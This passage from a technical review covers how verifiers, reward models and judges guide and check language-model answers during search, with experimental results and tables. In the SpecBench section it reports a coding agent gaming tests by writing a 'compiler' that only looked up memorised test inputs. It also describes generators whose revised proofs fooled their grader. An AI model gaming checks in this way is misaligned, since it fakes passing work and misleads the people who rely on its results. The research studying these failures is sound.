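The system writes five solutions independently in this way and returns the most common answer. A larger α means more trust in the verifier. If two steps have score products of 0.86 and 0.54, the better one is 1.6 times as likely to be accepted at α = 1 and about 100 times as likely at α = 10.

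Fadeeva and colleagues tested this on five sets of questions in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The generator was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, and both scores came from versions of a 7-billion-parameter PRM. The verifier was therefore larger than the generator, and weak only in that it made errors.

| Method | Average accuracy | Estimated compute (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
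| One answer | 47.9% | 2 |
| Majority vote, 25 answers | 56.2% | 45 |
| Weighted voting, 25 answers | 59.4% | 253 |
| Beam search, step correctness | 46.0% | 339 |
| Beam search, chance of success, then a vote | 60.7% | 217 |
| Guided sampling, then a vote (α = 10) | 63.1% | 290 |

The compute figure for guided sampling assumes that the two verifiers share most of their work, which the tested version did not do.

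Most of the gain over ordinary beam search came from using both scores, which raised the result from 46.0% to 53.6%, and from adding a vote, which raised it to 60.8%. Replacing the beam with guided sampling added only 2.3 points more. The advantage also depends on the generator. With Gemma 3 4B, guided sampling reached 70.4%, almost the same as the 70.2% from weighted voting at equal estimated compute.

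On subsets of 100 problems, guided sampling stayed fairly stable as the budget grew, while beam search guided by step correctness began to get worse at a width of about five on olympiad mathematics and three on science questions. The independent solutions from guided sampling also differed more from one another than those in a beam.

With a much smaller verifier, the gain over a majority vote nearly disappeared. Fadeeva and colleagues trained verifiers with under 20 million parameters that take the generator's internal states as input. At its best setting, sampling guided by these verifiers reached 56.2%, compared with 55.5% for a majority vote among 25 answers, and used about a quarter less compute than the vote. Beam search guided by the small verifier's estimate of success averaged 42.6%, about the same as a single answer.

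### What each method needs from its verifier

| | Score for partial solutions | What the theory assumes | How it settles the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohatgi and colleagues | Estimated average reward | Every score is within a fixed factor of the truth | Exact reward in the main guarantee |
| He and colleagues | The generator's own probability | The generator clearly prefers the best path throughout | Reward model with a small average error |
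| Fadeeva and colleagues | Step correctness and chance of success | Scores are exact | Majority vote |

In practice, Fadeeva and colleagues' method often departs from its theory. At α = 10, it rejected all five proposals on 67% of steps. They also bound the effect of small score errors, but the bound grows with α and with the length of the solution. If a verifier overrates a whole solution by at most 10%, the total variation distance is at most 0.05 at α = 1 and 0.44 at α = 10. If it can overrate each of eight steps by 10%, the bound at α = 10 is 0.999, almost the maximum possible distance of 1.

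None of the methods can reliably correct a verifier that gives higher scores to a wrong line of reasoning from start to finish. One science question was whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. The verifier gave higher scores to solutions based on whether the words were related in meaning, and guided sampling returned the wrong answer where a plain majority vote was right. Voting over the guided solutions did not help because the same error had influenced all of them.

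The backtracking walk has a similar weakness if the verifier also scores finished answers, because it then returns wrong answers in proportion to their inflated scores. Its main guarantee requires every score to be within a fixed factor of the true value, so it doesn't hold if a dead end, whose true value is zero, gets any positive score. An exact final check would reject the wrong answers, but the walk could still waste many moves on paths that lead to them.

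Ordinary validation may not reveal these problems. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which a verifier's average error on the generator's usual output is tiny, but no search relying only on its scores can reliably find the best answer. A small average squared error can be enough for a cautious rule that chooses among finished answers, but not for a search over many steps, because good partial solutions may be too rare for errors on them to affect the average.

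## When the generator is stronger than its verifier

Iyengar's experiments showed that wrong programs are more likely to pass unit tests when they come from stronger generators. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect using language models as verifiers. These models read a solution, write out a check and end with a verdict of correct or incorrect. A weaker verifier here is one that can solve fewer of the problems itself.

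### Fifteen models in both roles

Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem and also verified solutions from all 15 models. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in college-level knowledge and 901 in reasoning about written text. Every problem had a known answer, which the verifiers did not see.

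The study measures success by the accuracy of the solutions the verifier keeps. For each problem, the verifier discards the solutions it judges incorrect, and the researchers calculate the share of the rest that are correct. If the verifier rejects all 64, they use the generator's ordinary accuracy instead. They then average these accuracies, weighting each problem equally. For example, if a verifier keeps eight solutions to one problem, all correct, and two to another, both wrong, the result is 50%, although 80% of the kept solutions are correct.

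This is the accuracy a user would get by picking a kept solution at random, which is also what accept-or-reject resampling achieves with a large budget. The procedure doesn't favor the highest-scoring solution, so drawing more than 64 solutions would make the estimate more precise without adding search pressure. The study therefore can't show the rise and later fall in accuracy that can occur with best-of-N.

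### Wrong answers from stronger generators

As the generators got stronger, the verifiers accepted slightly more of the correct answers but rejected far fewer of the wrong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The trend was similar in all three subject areas and for nearly every verifier.

Strong generators fail mostly on hard problems, so their mistakes might be harder to detect only because the problems are harder. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues calculated rejection rates only on problems where every generator had given at least one wrong answer, and drew one wrong answer per problem from each generator.

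Qwen3-32B also comes from the same developer as the verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, while Llama-3.1-8B does not. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that verification helped less when the generator and verifier produced similar solutions. Stronger problem solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. Some of the drop from 68% to 17% may therefore come from the resemblance between Qwen3-32B and its verifier. But this can't explain the whole trend, which also appeared with verifiers from other developers.

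Zhou and colleagues found the same trend in further checks with two verifiers that reason at length before giving a verdict, another with 235 billion parameters, and two different prompts, one of which included an instruction to solve the problem first. In every case, the verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the generator got stronger.

### Consistent mistakes and visible slips

The researchers' explanation is that a strong generator's solution usually stays consistent after a mistake, while a weak generator's often contradicts itself. In one problem, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 (probability 1/36) or both pick an odd prime (probability 25/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

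Llama-3.1-8B identified these cases correctly, along with the case that gives an odd sum. It then added all three probabilities and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B detected the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out the right answer.

GPT-4o overlooked the case where both people pick 2, then reasoned consistently from that mistake to an answer of 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution and repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd. It had solved the same problem while checking the other solution, so it could do the necessary mathematics.

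To see whether this pattern was general, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. These surface errors became less common as the generators got stronger.

That supports the explanation but does not show that surface errors cause the rejections, because stronger generators' solutions differ in many other ways. GPT-4.1-mini may also miss more slips in polished solutions, as the verifiers do. A more direct test would be to repair the surface errors in weak generators' solutions, leave the final answers wrong, and check whether verifiers accept more of them.

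*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a similar shift in newer models that wrote proofs in a simple formal language. Weaker models made mostly syntax errors, while Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 made mostly semantic errors.

Another possible reason is that strong generators correct their more obvious mistakes before they finish. Lu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found signs of self-checking in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They suggest that self-checking leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. A different verifier might also miss many of the remaining mistakes. But Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3 with its long reasoning turned off, so self-checking probably explains less of their result.

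### What the same verifier adds to each generator

Suppose a weak generator is right 30% of the time and a strong one 90%. Assume that the verifier rejects 68% of the weak generator's wrong answers and 17% of the strong one's, as Qwen2.5-72B did, and accepts 90% and 100% of their correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers from each:

| | Weak generator | Strong generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 300 | 900 |
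| Wrong answers | 700 | 100 |
| Correct answers accepted | 270 | 900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 224 | 83 |
| Accuracy before verification | 30% | 90% |
| Accuracy after verification | 55% | 92% |

The verifier removes 476 wrong answers from the weak generator's pool and only 17 from the strong generator's. The strong generator gains less partly because it has less room to improve, and partly because the verifier catches a smaller share of its mistakes. If the verifier caught them at the rate it catches the weak generator's, the strong generator's accuracy would rise to 97%.

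The strong generator is still much more accurate after verification, which fits the 2021 finding that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. The final gap can be smaller when the generators' initial accuracies are closer. For example, a generator with 80% initial accuracy would also reach 92% with the weak generator's acceptance rates.

Zhou and colleagues observed something like this with GPT-4o as the verifier. On 181 mathematics problems that the 15 models solved 70–80% of the time on average, verification shrank Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Across all problems in each subject area, verification usually closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

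Pairing a small generator with a strong verifier can therefore be more efficient than using the strong model alone. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its verifier, while GPT-4o alone reached 95.2%. GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens to check a solution and 482 to produce one. The pairing saves GPT-4o tokens only if it checks one or two solutions per problem, which would usually be enough for resampling with a generator this accurate. Checking all 64 would take about 12,000 tokens, many more than solving the problem with GPT-4o.

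### Weak generators' accepted work is still wrong more often

Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker generators have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. This is consistent with weaker generators' mistakes being easier to detect, because, as with Iyengar's unit tests, the number of mistakes outweighs the better detection. In the table above, the weak generator makes seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, so 45% of its accepted answers are wrong, compared with 8% of the strong one's.

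Recent coding agents show the same pattern on much larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 tasks ranging from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Tests visible to the agents checked features one at a time, while hidden tests combined them. For a database, a visible test might check joining tables or grouping rows, and a hidden test might check both in one query.

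Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but even the strongest passed fewer of the hidden ones, and weaker models failed more of them. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorized test inputs. The pass rates measure how much of the passing work is faulty, not how hard each fault is to find.

Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger generator did not overoptimise more concerns a third quantity:

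| Study | What it measures | Change as the generator gets stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Chance that a verifier rejects a wrong answer | Falls |
| Stroebl and colleagues | Share of accepted programs that are wrong | Falls |
| Gao and colleagues | How search affects the proxy reward and the true reward | Overoptimisation stays about the same |

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, best-of-N compared answers only with others from the same generator, so it would choose the same answers even if the verifier overrated everything from the larger generator by the same amount. If the verifier instead accepted every answer above a fixed score, that overrating would let more wrong answers through. A stronger generator's mistakes could therefore pass such a verifier more often without making the best-of-N curve turn down sooner.

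This fits Iyengar's finding that reward models were more lenient toward a stronger generator, but that most of this difference disappeared once each generator had its own threshold. The verifiers in Zhou and colleagues' study give only a verdict, so developers have no threshold to adjust.

### When a stronger verifier makes little difference

When mistakes are harder to detect, a better verifier may not help much more than a weak one. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o helped much more in some cases, but the two gave similarly small gains with strong generators and on very easy or very hard problems. In mathematics, the gains in each of these cases were at most about 10 percentage points.

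A more capable verifier has little advantage over a smaller one in three cases. When the generator is strong, both verifiers accept many of its mistakes. On easy problems, even the smaller verifier recognizes most correct answers. On the hardest problems, the more capable verifier still can't solve enough of them to judge answers much better.

A verifier's ability to solve problems matters because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On one hard probability question, the generator correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the solution. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected solutions in the hard group, it had made this kind of mistake in its own reasoning 39.1% of the time.

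A verifier that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than chance on multiple-choice questions. Suppose there are three options and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, so its true positive and true negative rates average 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Zhou and colleagues found below-chance averages on hard text-reasoning questions.

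A developer can't choose a verifier by its solving score alone. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points.

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing verifiers on a small set of labeled answers and, if their accuracy is similar, using the one that needs less compute. Those answers should come from the generator the system will use, because a verifier's false positive rate depends on the kinds of mistakes the generator makes (*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, 2026). A verifier that catches artificial errors, or another model's errors, may still miss most of the errors this generator makes.

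### Tests with newer models

The models in Zhou and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025 and are far weaker than today's best. The closest later test with frontier-lab models is in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), where DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro judged short Python programs without running them. All the programs had passed the original MBPP tests, but some had failed the extra MBPP+ tests. Zhang measured the judges by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a judge scores a correct program above a wrong one.

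| Judge | Programs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model | The judge's own programs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.894 | 0.617 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.786 | 0.639 |

Random guessing would score 0.5, so both judges were only slightly better than chance on their own programs. They did about as badly on each other's programs, and the results were inconclusive on whether judging its own work affects a model's score. GPT-5.6 scored higher on the two models' programs, but still far lower than any of the three judges scored on the small model's programs.

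This measure compares correct and wrong programs from the same generator, so changing the threshold would not improve it. The result suggests that the stronger models' wrong programs are harder to tell from their correct ones, apart from any tendency of the verifier to score all their programs higher.

However, Zhang treats the comparison as exploratory, because the two sets of programs differ in more than the strength of their generator. About 80% of the stronger models' wrong programs were for tasks with no correct program, so the judges may partly have been recognizing tasks with poor tests. The extra tests can also be wrong. Zhang audited 2,821 small-model programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that only 48% were wrong. If many of the stronger models' supposed mistakes were in fact correct, the judges were better than their scores suggest.

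Pandit and colleagues report how well the math verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B finds the first wrong step in a solution. It scored 78.3 on an older benchmark with solutions from weak and medium-strength models, but 37.3 on their own benchmark, which has solutions from much stronger models. The newer problems were also harder and more often required a proof, so the generators' strength is only one possible cause of the drop.

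Verifiers have improved too. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared four smaller open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifiers of olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. When accuracy on correct proofs and accuracy on flawed proofs were averaged, scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study did not compare generators of different strength, but it shows that fairly small verifiers can now do much better than chance on hard proofs.

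The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often on average than the larger models. Both groups rejected correct proofs at almost the same rate. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes repeated a proof's faulty argument and endorsed it, as Qwen2.5-72B had done with the primes. It also sometimes supplied a missing step itself and then accepted the proof as complete.

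Better instructions helped the verifier find errors. Under one prompt, it had to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. For nearly all of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of 12 such prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to the right error. But Naik and colleagues had refined the prompts on those same proofs, and with these prompts the model could reject more than a third of correct proofs. The experiment suggests that the model can often find errors that it misses under ordinary instructions.

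A weaker verifier can also improve a frontier generator's results. Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, choose among GPT-5.5's five attempts at each Terminal-Bench V2 task. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, a little over a third of the possible gain, since perfect selection would have reached 92.1%.

In their method, the verifier assigns a probability to each possible score, and the system averages the scores using those probabilities as weights. Averaging keeps small differences that would be lost if the system used only the most likely score. In one task, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had to speed up a database query without changing its results. One attempt never compared the old and new results on the real database. The verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged this but expressed only a mild preference for the better attempt, calling it "slightly cleaner".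 With only the most likely score, this comparison could have ended in a tie, as happened in 27% of comparisons on the benchmark.

Unlike the generators in these tests, the one in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) revised its answers in response to the verifier's criticism. It wrote proofs, and a separate copy of the same model graded them and gave feedback for the next revision. Some of the resulting proofs were deeply flawed, yet the grader accepted them almost completely. The paper hypothesizes that the revisions themselves made the proofs look sound to the grader. A generator can fix every fault the grader points out and still leave faults the grader cannot detect.

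## Combining weak verifiers and calling on a stronger one

Combining the verdicts of several verifiers can work much better than relying on one if they make different mistakes, because one verifier may catch an error that another misses. The best evidence comes from Weaver, a method that Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues introduced in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Weaver's verifiers are weak in that they make many errors, although some are as large as the generator.

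The simplest way to combine verifiers is to average their scores, which counts good and bad verifiers equally. Giving better verifiers more weight raised accuracy by up to 11.2 percentage points, but the researchers calculated those weights from correct labels for every answer, which no developer would have. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by about 20% on average. Weaver is an attempt to find good weights with that few labels.

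### How Weaver weights its verifiers

Weaver needs labels for only 5 to 10 questions per benchmark. It works in five steps:

1. Put the scores on one scale. Some verifiers return probabilities and others return unbounded numbers, so Weaver rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Turn the scores into votes. Weaver uses the labeled questions to set a cutoff and counts any score above it as a vote that the answer is correct.
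3. Drop uninformative verifiers. If between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, Weaver removes any verifier that accepts less than 20% or more than 80% of them.
4. Estimate the accuracy of each remaining verifier from how often pairs of verifiers agree.
5. Use these estimates to calculate the probability that each answer is correct, and return the answer with the highest probability.

How often two verifiers agree is evidence of how accurate they are, because two good verifiers are usually both right and so usually agree. Suppose half of all answers are correct and three verifiers make independent errors. Verifier A judges 90% of answers correctly, while B and C each judge 60% correctly. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of answers. A and C also agree on 58%, but B and C agree on only 52%.

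Verifiers' accuracies can also be calculated from how often they agree. A verifier's edge is defined here as twice its accuracy minus one, which is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B and C. For any pair, twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product of the two edges. The three agreement rates therefore give products of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so A's edge is √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, which means its accuracy is 0.9. This method requires knowing how many answers are correct overall, which Weaver estimates from its few labels. It also requires most verifiers to be better than chance, because verifiers that were wrong as often as these are right would agree at the same rates.

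The estimated accuracies then determine how much each vote counts:

| Verifiers that accept the answer | Average vote | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 95% |
| A and one other | 0.67 | 90% |
| A only | 0.33 | 80% |
| B and C only | 0.67 | 20% |
| B or C only | 0.33 | 10% |
| None | 0 | 5% |

A plain average ranks an answer that only B and C accept above one that only A accepts, although the answer A accepts is four times as likely to be correct. A majority vote of the three verifiers judges 79% of answers correctly, which is worse than A alone. With the right weights, B and C can't outvote A, but their votes still help choose among the answers that A accepts.

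Shared errors can ruin these estimates. Suppose B and C are each still right 60% of the time, but they come from the same base model and share many mistakes, so they agree on 76% of answers instead of 52%. The same calculation now puts the accuracy of B and C at 86% and that of A at 61%, almost the reverse of the truth, and the weighted vote follows the two worse verifiers. One such pair would matter less among dozens of verifiers, but a large group with the same errors could have a similar effect.

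### Results with 33 verifiers

In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct generated 100 answers to each question, and 33 reward models and judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters evaluated them. The benchmarks were MATH-500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and a set of college-level questions from MMLU, an older test of general knowledge.

| | One answer | Majority vote | Weaver | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
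| MATH-500 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| GPQA | 42.9% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| MMLU, college level | 82.6% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.9% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |
| Average | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed almost four-fifths of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection. Its average score was about the same as that of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, although Weaver's generator had no special training in reasoning.

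The preparation steps improved accuracy substantially. In separate tests, replacing the fitted cutoffs with a fixed cutoff of 0.5 lowered average accuracy from 87.5% to 79.0%, and dropping verifiers with extreme acceptance rates raised it from 79.4% to 85.2%. Results differed on how many labels the method needs. In one test, it reached 87.5% with labels for 1% of the questions, while in another it reached 84.5% with 1% and needed 5% to reach 87.5%.

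Part of Weaver's advantage comes from identifying good verifiers. The top reward model on a public leaderboard scored 78.2% on MATH-500, hardly better than a single answer. But the best reward model on MATH-500 scored 94.4% by itself, slightly above Weaver, so a developer who knew to use it would not have needed the other 32. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, Weaver beat the best single reward model by 14 and 8 points, so combining verifiers helped there.

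The results support weak verifiers much less strongly when the models are smaller. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the answers and no verifier had more than 8 billion parameters, Weaver averaged 70.0%, closing about a third of the gap between majority voting (57.2%) and perfect selection (97.4%).

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested up to 1,024 answers per question, and Weaver gained more from the extra answers than the alternatives did. Performance could still decline with more answers, but the formula they fitted could not predict this because it can only rise toward a ceiling. On MATH-500, that ceiling is about 94%, while coverage approaches 100%. If some wrong answers get every verifier's vote, a larger search will find more of them, and no weighting of the votes can separate them from correct answers with the same votes.

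### A small verifier trained on the combined votes

Running 33 verifiers on 100 answers takes about 35 times as much compute as writing the answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a single verifier with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score from a question and an answer. Using it instead cut verification compute by 99.97% and total compute, including generation, by about 97%.

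The paper says in one place that the small verifier kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and in others that it kept 98.2%, and it sometimes describes these figures as shares of Weaver's gain. Its detailed results fit better with shares of accuracy. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the small verifier reached 86.0% and the full system reached 87.9% in the same test, so the small verifier kept 98% of the accuracy but about 90% of the gain over a single answer.

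These results come from training the small verifier on 80% of a benchmark's questions and testing it on the rest. With 20% for training, accuracy on MATH-500 was 83.9%, close to that of a majority vote, and with 5% it was 78.4%, close to that of a single answer. A developer would therefore have to run the full set of verifiers on many similar questions before replacing it with the small one.

### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

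Weaver's calculations treat the verifiers' errors as independent. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that the scores of two verifiers have an average correlation of only about 0.03, but this average can hide groups of verifiers that share errors. They also found that gains shrank as they added verifiers, which they attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. Using five scores from the best reward model, each from a different prompt, lowered accuracy on two of three benchmarks, while combining the five best reward models raised it on all three.

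*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used Weaver's data to test the assumption that verifiers' errors are independent. An older method that relies on this assumption did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings. The paper's alternative uses no labels and looks for signs of dependence in groups of three verifiers. If their errors are independent, the ratio of how much all three vary together to how much two of them do depends only on the third. If the ratio changes with the choice of the other two, the errors cannot be independent. FUSE adjusts the verifiers' cutoffs to reduce these inconsistencies before it estimates their accuracy. It selected answers about as well as Weaver, which suggests that dependence between verifiers can be partly corrected.

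Shared errors matter even more when an answer must pass several checks in a row. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* calculates the effect for a generator that is right half the time. Each check accepts every correct answer and, on average, 30% of wrong ones. In the correlated case, the results of two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Checks passed | Accepted answers that are wrong, independent errors | Accepted answers that are wrong, correlated errors |
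|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Later checks help less because the wrong answers that pass the early ones tend to fool this kind of verifier. Wrong answers that pass every check limit accuracy however many checks the system adds, just as a test suite's false positives do. If the checks also reject some correct answers, adding more can lower accuracy.

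These figures come from a model, but the paper also cites a 2026 measurement by Kohli, in which nine leading judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A single verifier may also make correlated errors on different answers to the same question, which a larger panel would not fix. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports such a pattern but has not separated it from differences in question difficulty.

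Adding a verifier that uses a different kind of evidence can help more than adding another similar judge. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a competition system that took a vote among five language models and called Z3, a program that checks logical formulas, only when the vote split three to two. This reserves the more reliable check for close votes, but it can't catch a mistake that all five models make.

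### Two thresholds for a cheap check

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study when a system should use a strong verifier rather than rely on a weak one. The weak verifier uses few resources but makes errors, and it gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. The strong verifier determines whether an answer is correct, but each use is resource-intensive. The system rejects answers that score below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the strong verifier.

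Suppose the weak scores are calibrated, meaning that 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as running 20 strong checks, accepting is better than checking only when the chance of error is below 1 in 20, so the upper threshold is 0.95. If rejecting a correct answer is as bad as running five strong checks, the lower threshold is 0.2. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a rule of this form is optimal when the scores are calibrated. To reduce the number of strong checks, the scores must also often fall above the upper threshold or below the lower one. A verifier that gave every answer a score of 0.5 could be calibrated, but the system would have to send every answer to the strong verifier.

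Real scores are often badly calibrated, so their algorithm learns the thresholds as it runs. The user sets limits on two error rates:

- Incorrect acceptance is the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without a strong check.
- Incorrect rejection is the share of correct answers that it rejects without one.

Whenever a strong check finds a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the upper threshold if the weak score was above it and lowers it slightly otherwise. With a limit of 5%, an upward step is 19 times as large as a downward one, so the threshold settles where about 5% of wrong answers score above it. The lower threshold works the same way in reverse, using correct answers.

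The algorithm also sends the strong verifier a random sample of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject. Without these checks, it could keep accepting wrong answers with high scores without detecting the errors. It gives these checks extra weight to make up for their rarity, so a check that had a 10% chance of happening counts ten times.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds for any questions, generator and weak verifier. With high probability, each error rate stays below its limit plus a margin that shrinks as more answers arrive. With random checks on 10% of confident verdicts, a step size of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and 3 points after 100,000. The algorithm did much better than this in practice, with final error rates between 4.3% and 5.3% on MATH problems when both limits were 5%.

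The limits apply to averages over all questions, so the system could make few mistakes on easy questions and many on hard ones. The limit on incorrect acceptance also caps the false positive rate, so most accepted answers to a hard problem can still be wrong, as with unit tests. The size of the search also matters, because Iyengar proves that a verifier with a low false positive rate behaves almost like a perfect one when there are few samples.

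Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on MATH and on small sudoku puzzles with a 4-by-4 grid. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and DeepSeek-Chat gave the weak scores. In the sudoku test, the system checked one digit at a time:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
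| Both limits at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak scores only | 33.6% | 0 |

The algorithm avoided almost half of the strong checks and lost about one point of accuracy. The tradeoff was worse on the hardest MATH problems, where it reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when it used the strong verifier on every answer. It saved less on these problems because the weak verifier was less decisive and its scores separated right from wrong answers less well.

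### Cheap scores that decide what to check

A system can also use the weak scores only to decide which answers to check first, and return only answers that pass the strong check. If the strong check is reliable, errors in the weak scores waste money but cannot cause the system to return a wrong answer. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies how to find a correct answer this way at the lowest cost.

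Suppose it takes 1 unit of compute to generate and score a candidate and 10 more to check it. One candidate in ten gets a high score, and half of those are correct. Only 1% of the rest are correct. Checking every candidate takes 11 units per candidate generated and finds a correct answer 5.9% of the time, so each correct answer takes about 186 units on average. Checking only high-scoring candidates takes an average of 2 units per candidate generated and finds a correct answer 5% of the time, or 40 units per correct answer.

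Dughmi and colleagues prove that, given how likely each score is and how often answers with that score pass, the best rule is to check a candidate when its chance of passing exceeds a threshold that is fixed for each problem. In practice, nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so their algorithm, ADAP, searches in rounds with growing budgets. In each round it generates new candidates, adds them to those it has not yet checked, and checks the ones with the highest scores. At the costs above, it generates 8 candidates and checks up to 6 in the first round, then generates 32 and checks up to 12, then generates 64 and checks up to 24. It stops as soon as one passes, so harder problems get a larger search.

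If a higher score never means a lower chance of passing, ADAP's expected cost is at most 154 times that of the best method with full knowledge. Some such assumption is necessary because, if correct answers could have any score, a method with full knowledge would check only candidates with the right score, while any other method might have to check nearly all of them.

The factor of 154 is too large to be of much practical use, so the experiments are better evidence for ADAP. Any method has to keep generating until a correct candidate appears, so at these costs, checking every candidate is never more than 11 times as expensive as the best method. ADAP's guarantee is better than the one for checking every candidate only when a check costs more than generating 153 candidates.

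They covered problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament and from LiveCodeBench, with a check again costing ten times as much as a candidate:

| | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per problem | 273.5 | 140.4 |
| Strong checks per problem | 154.6 | 60.7 |
| Success of the best fixed plan at the same cost | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| Cost of a fixed plan that always succeeds, relative to ADAP | 2.53 | 5.07 |
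| Lowest possible cost with hindsight, relative to ADAP | 0.33 | 0.24 |

A fixed plan generates and checks the same number of candidates for every problem. ADAP beat the best fixed plans, which the researchers chose with hindsight. But it used the weak scores to skip fewer than half of the possible checks on mathematics candidates.

ADAP succeeded every time because the researchers kept only problems with at least one correct sampled answer, which removed 33 of the 60 mathematics problems. ADAP would never stop on a problem the generator can't solve, so a real system needs a compute limit and has to return no answer when it reaches that limit.

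### A stronger check that people can afford

Both methods need a strong check for the task, but the experiments used checks that real users would lack. Kiyani and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each MATH answer with an answer key and had a program compare each sudoku digit with the solution. Dughmi and colleagues used published answers and hidden tests. These stand in for checks available in practice, such as a proof checker, a laboratory measurement or an expert's review.

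The price of that check determines which method is practical. A computer can easily make 155 checks per problem, but few people could pay a mathematician to do so. Two or three expert reviews per problem, as in Kiyani and colleagues' experiments, might be affordable for important work. If the strong check also makes mistakes, ADAP will return some wrong answers, and searching longer will make them more common on hard problems, as it did with incomplete unit tests. When nobody can reliably judge an answer, developers can still combine weak verifiers, but they have no dependable way to tell which errors the verifiers share.

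## Selection rules that distrust very high scores

A developer whose only check is an imperfect verifier can still change how the system uses its scores. In best-of-N with a large N, the top score often overstates the answer's quality, so researchers have proposed rules that sometimes pass over the top-scoring answer or lower suspicious scores before choosing. These rules make a large search safer but can also make it less likely to return an answer that is both rare and excellent.

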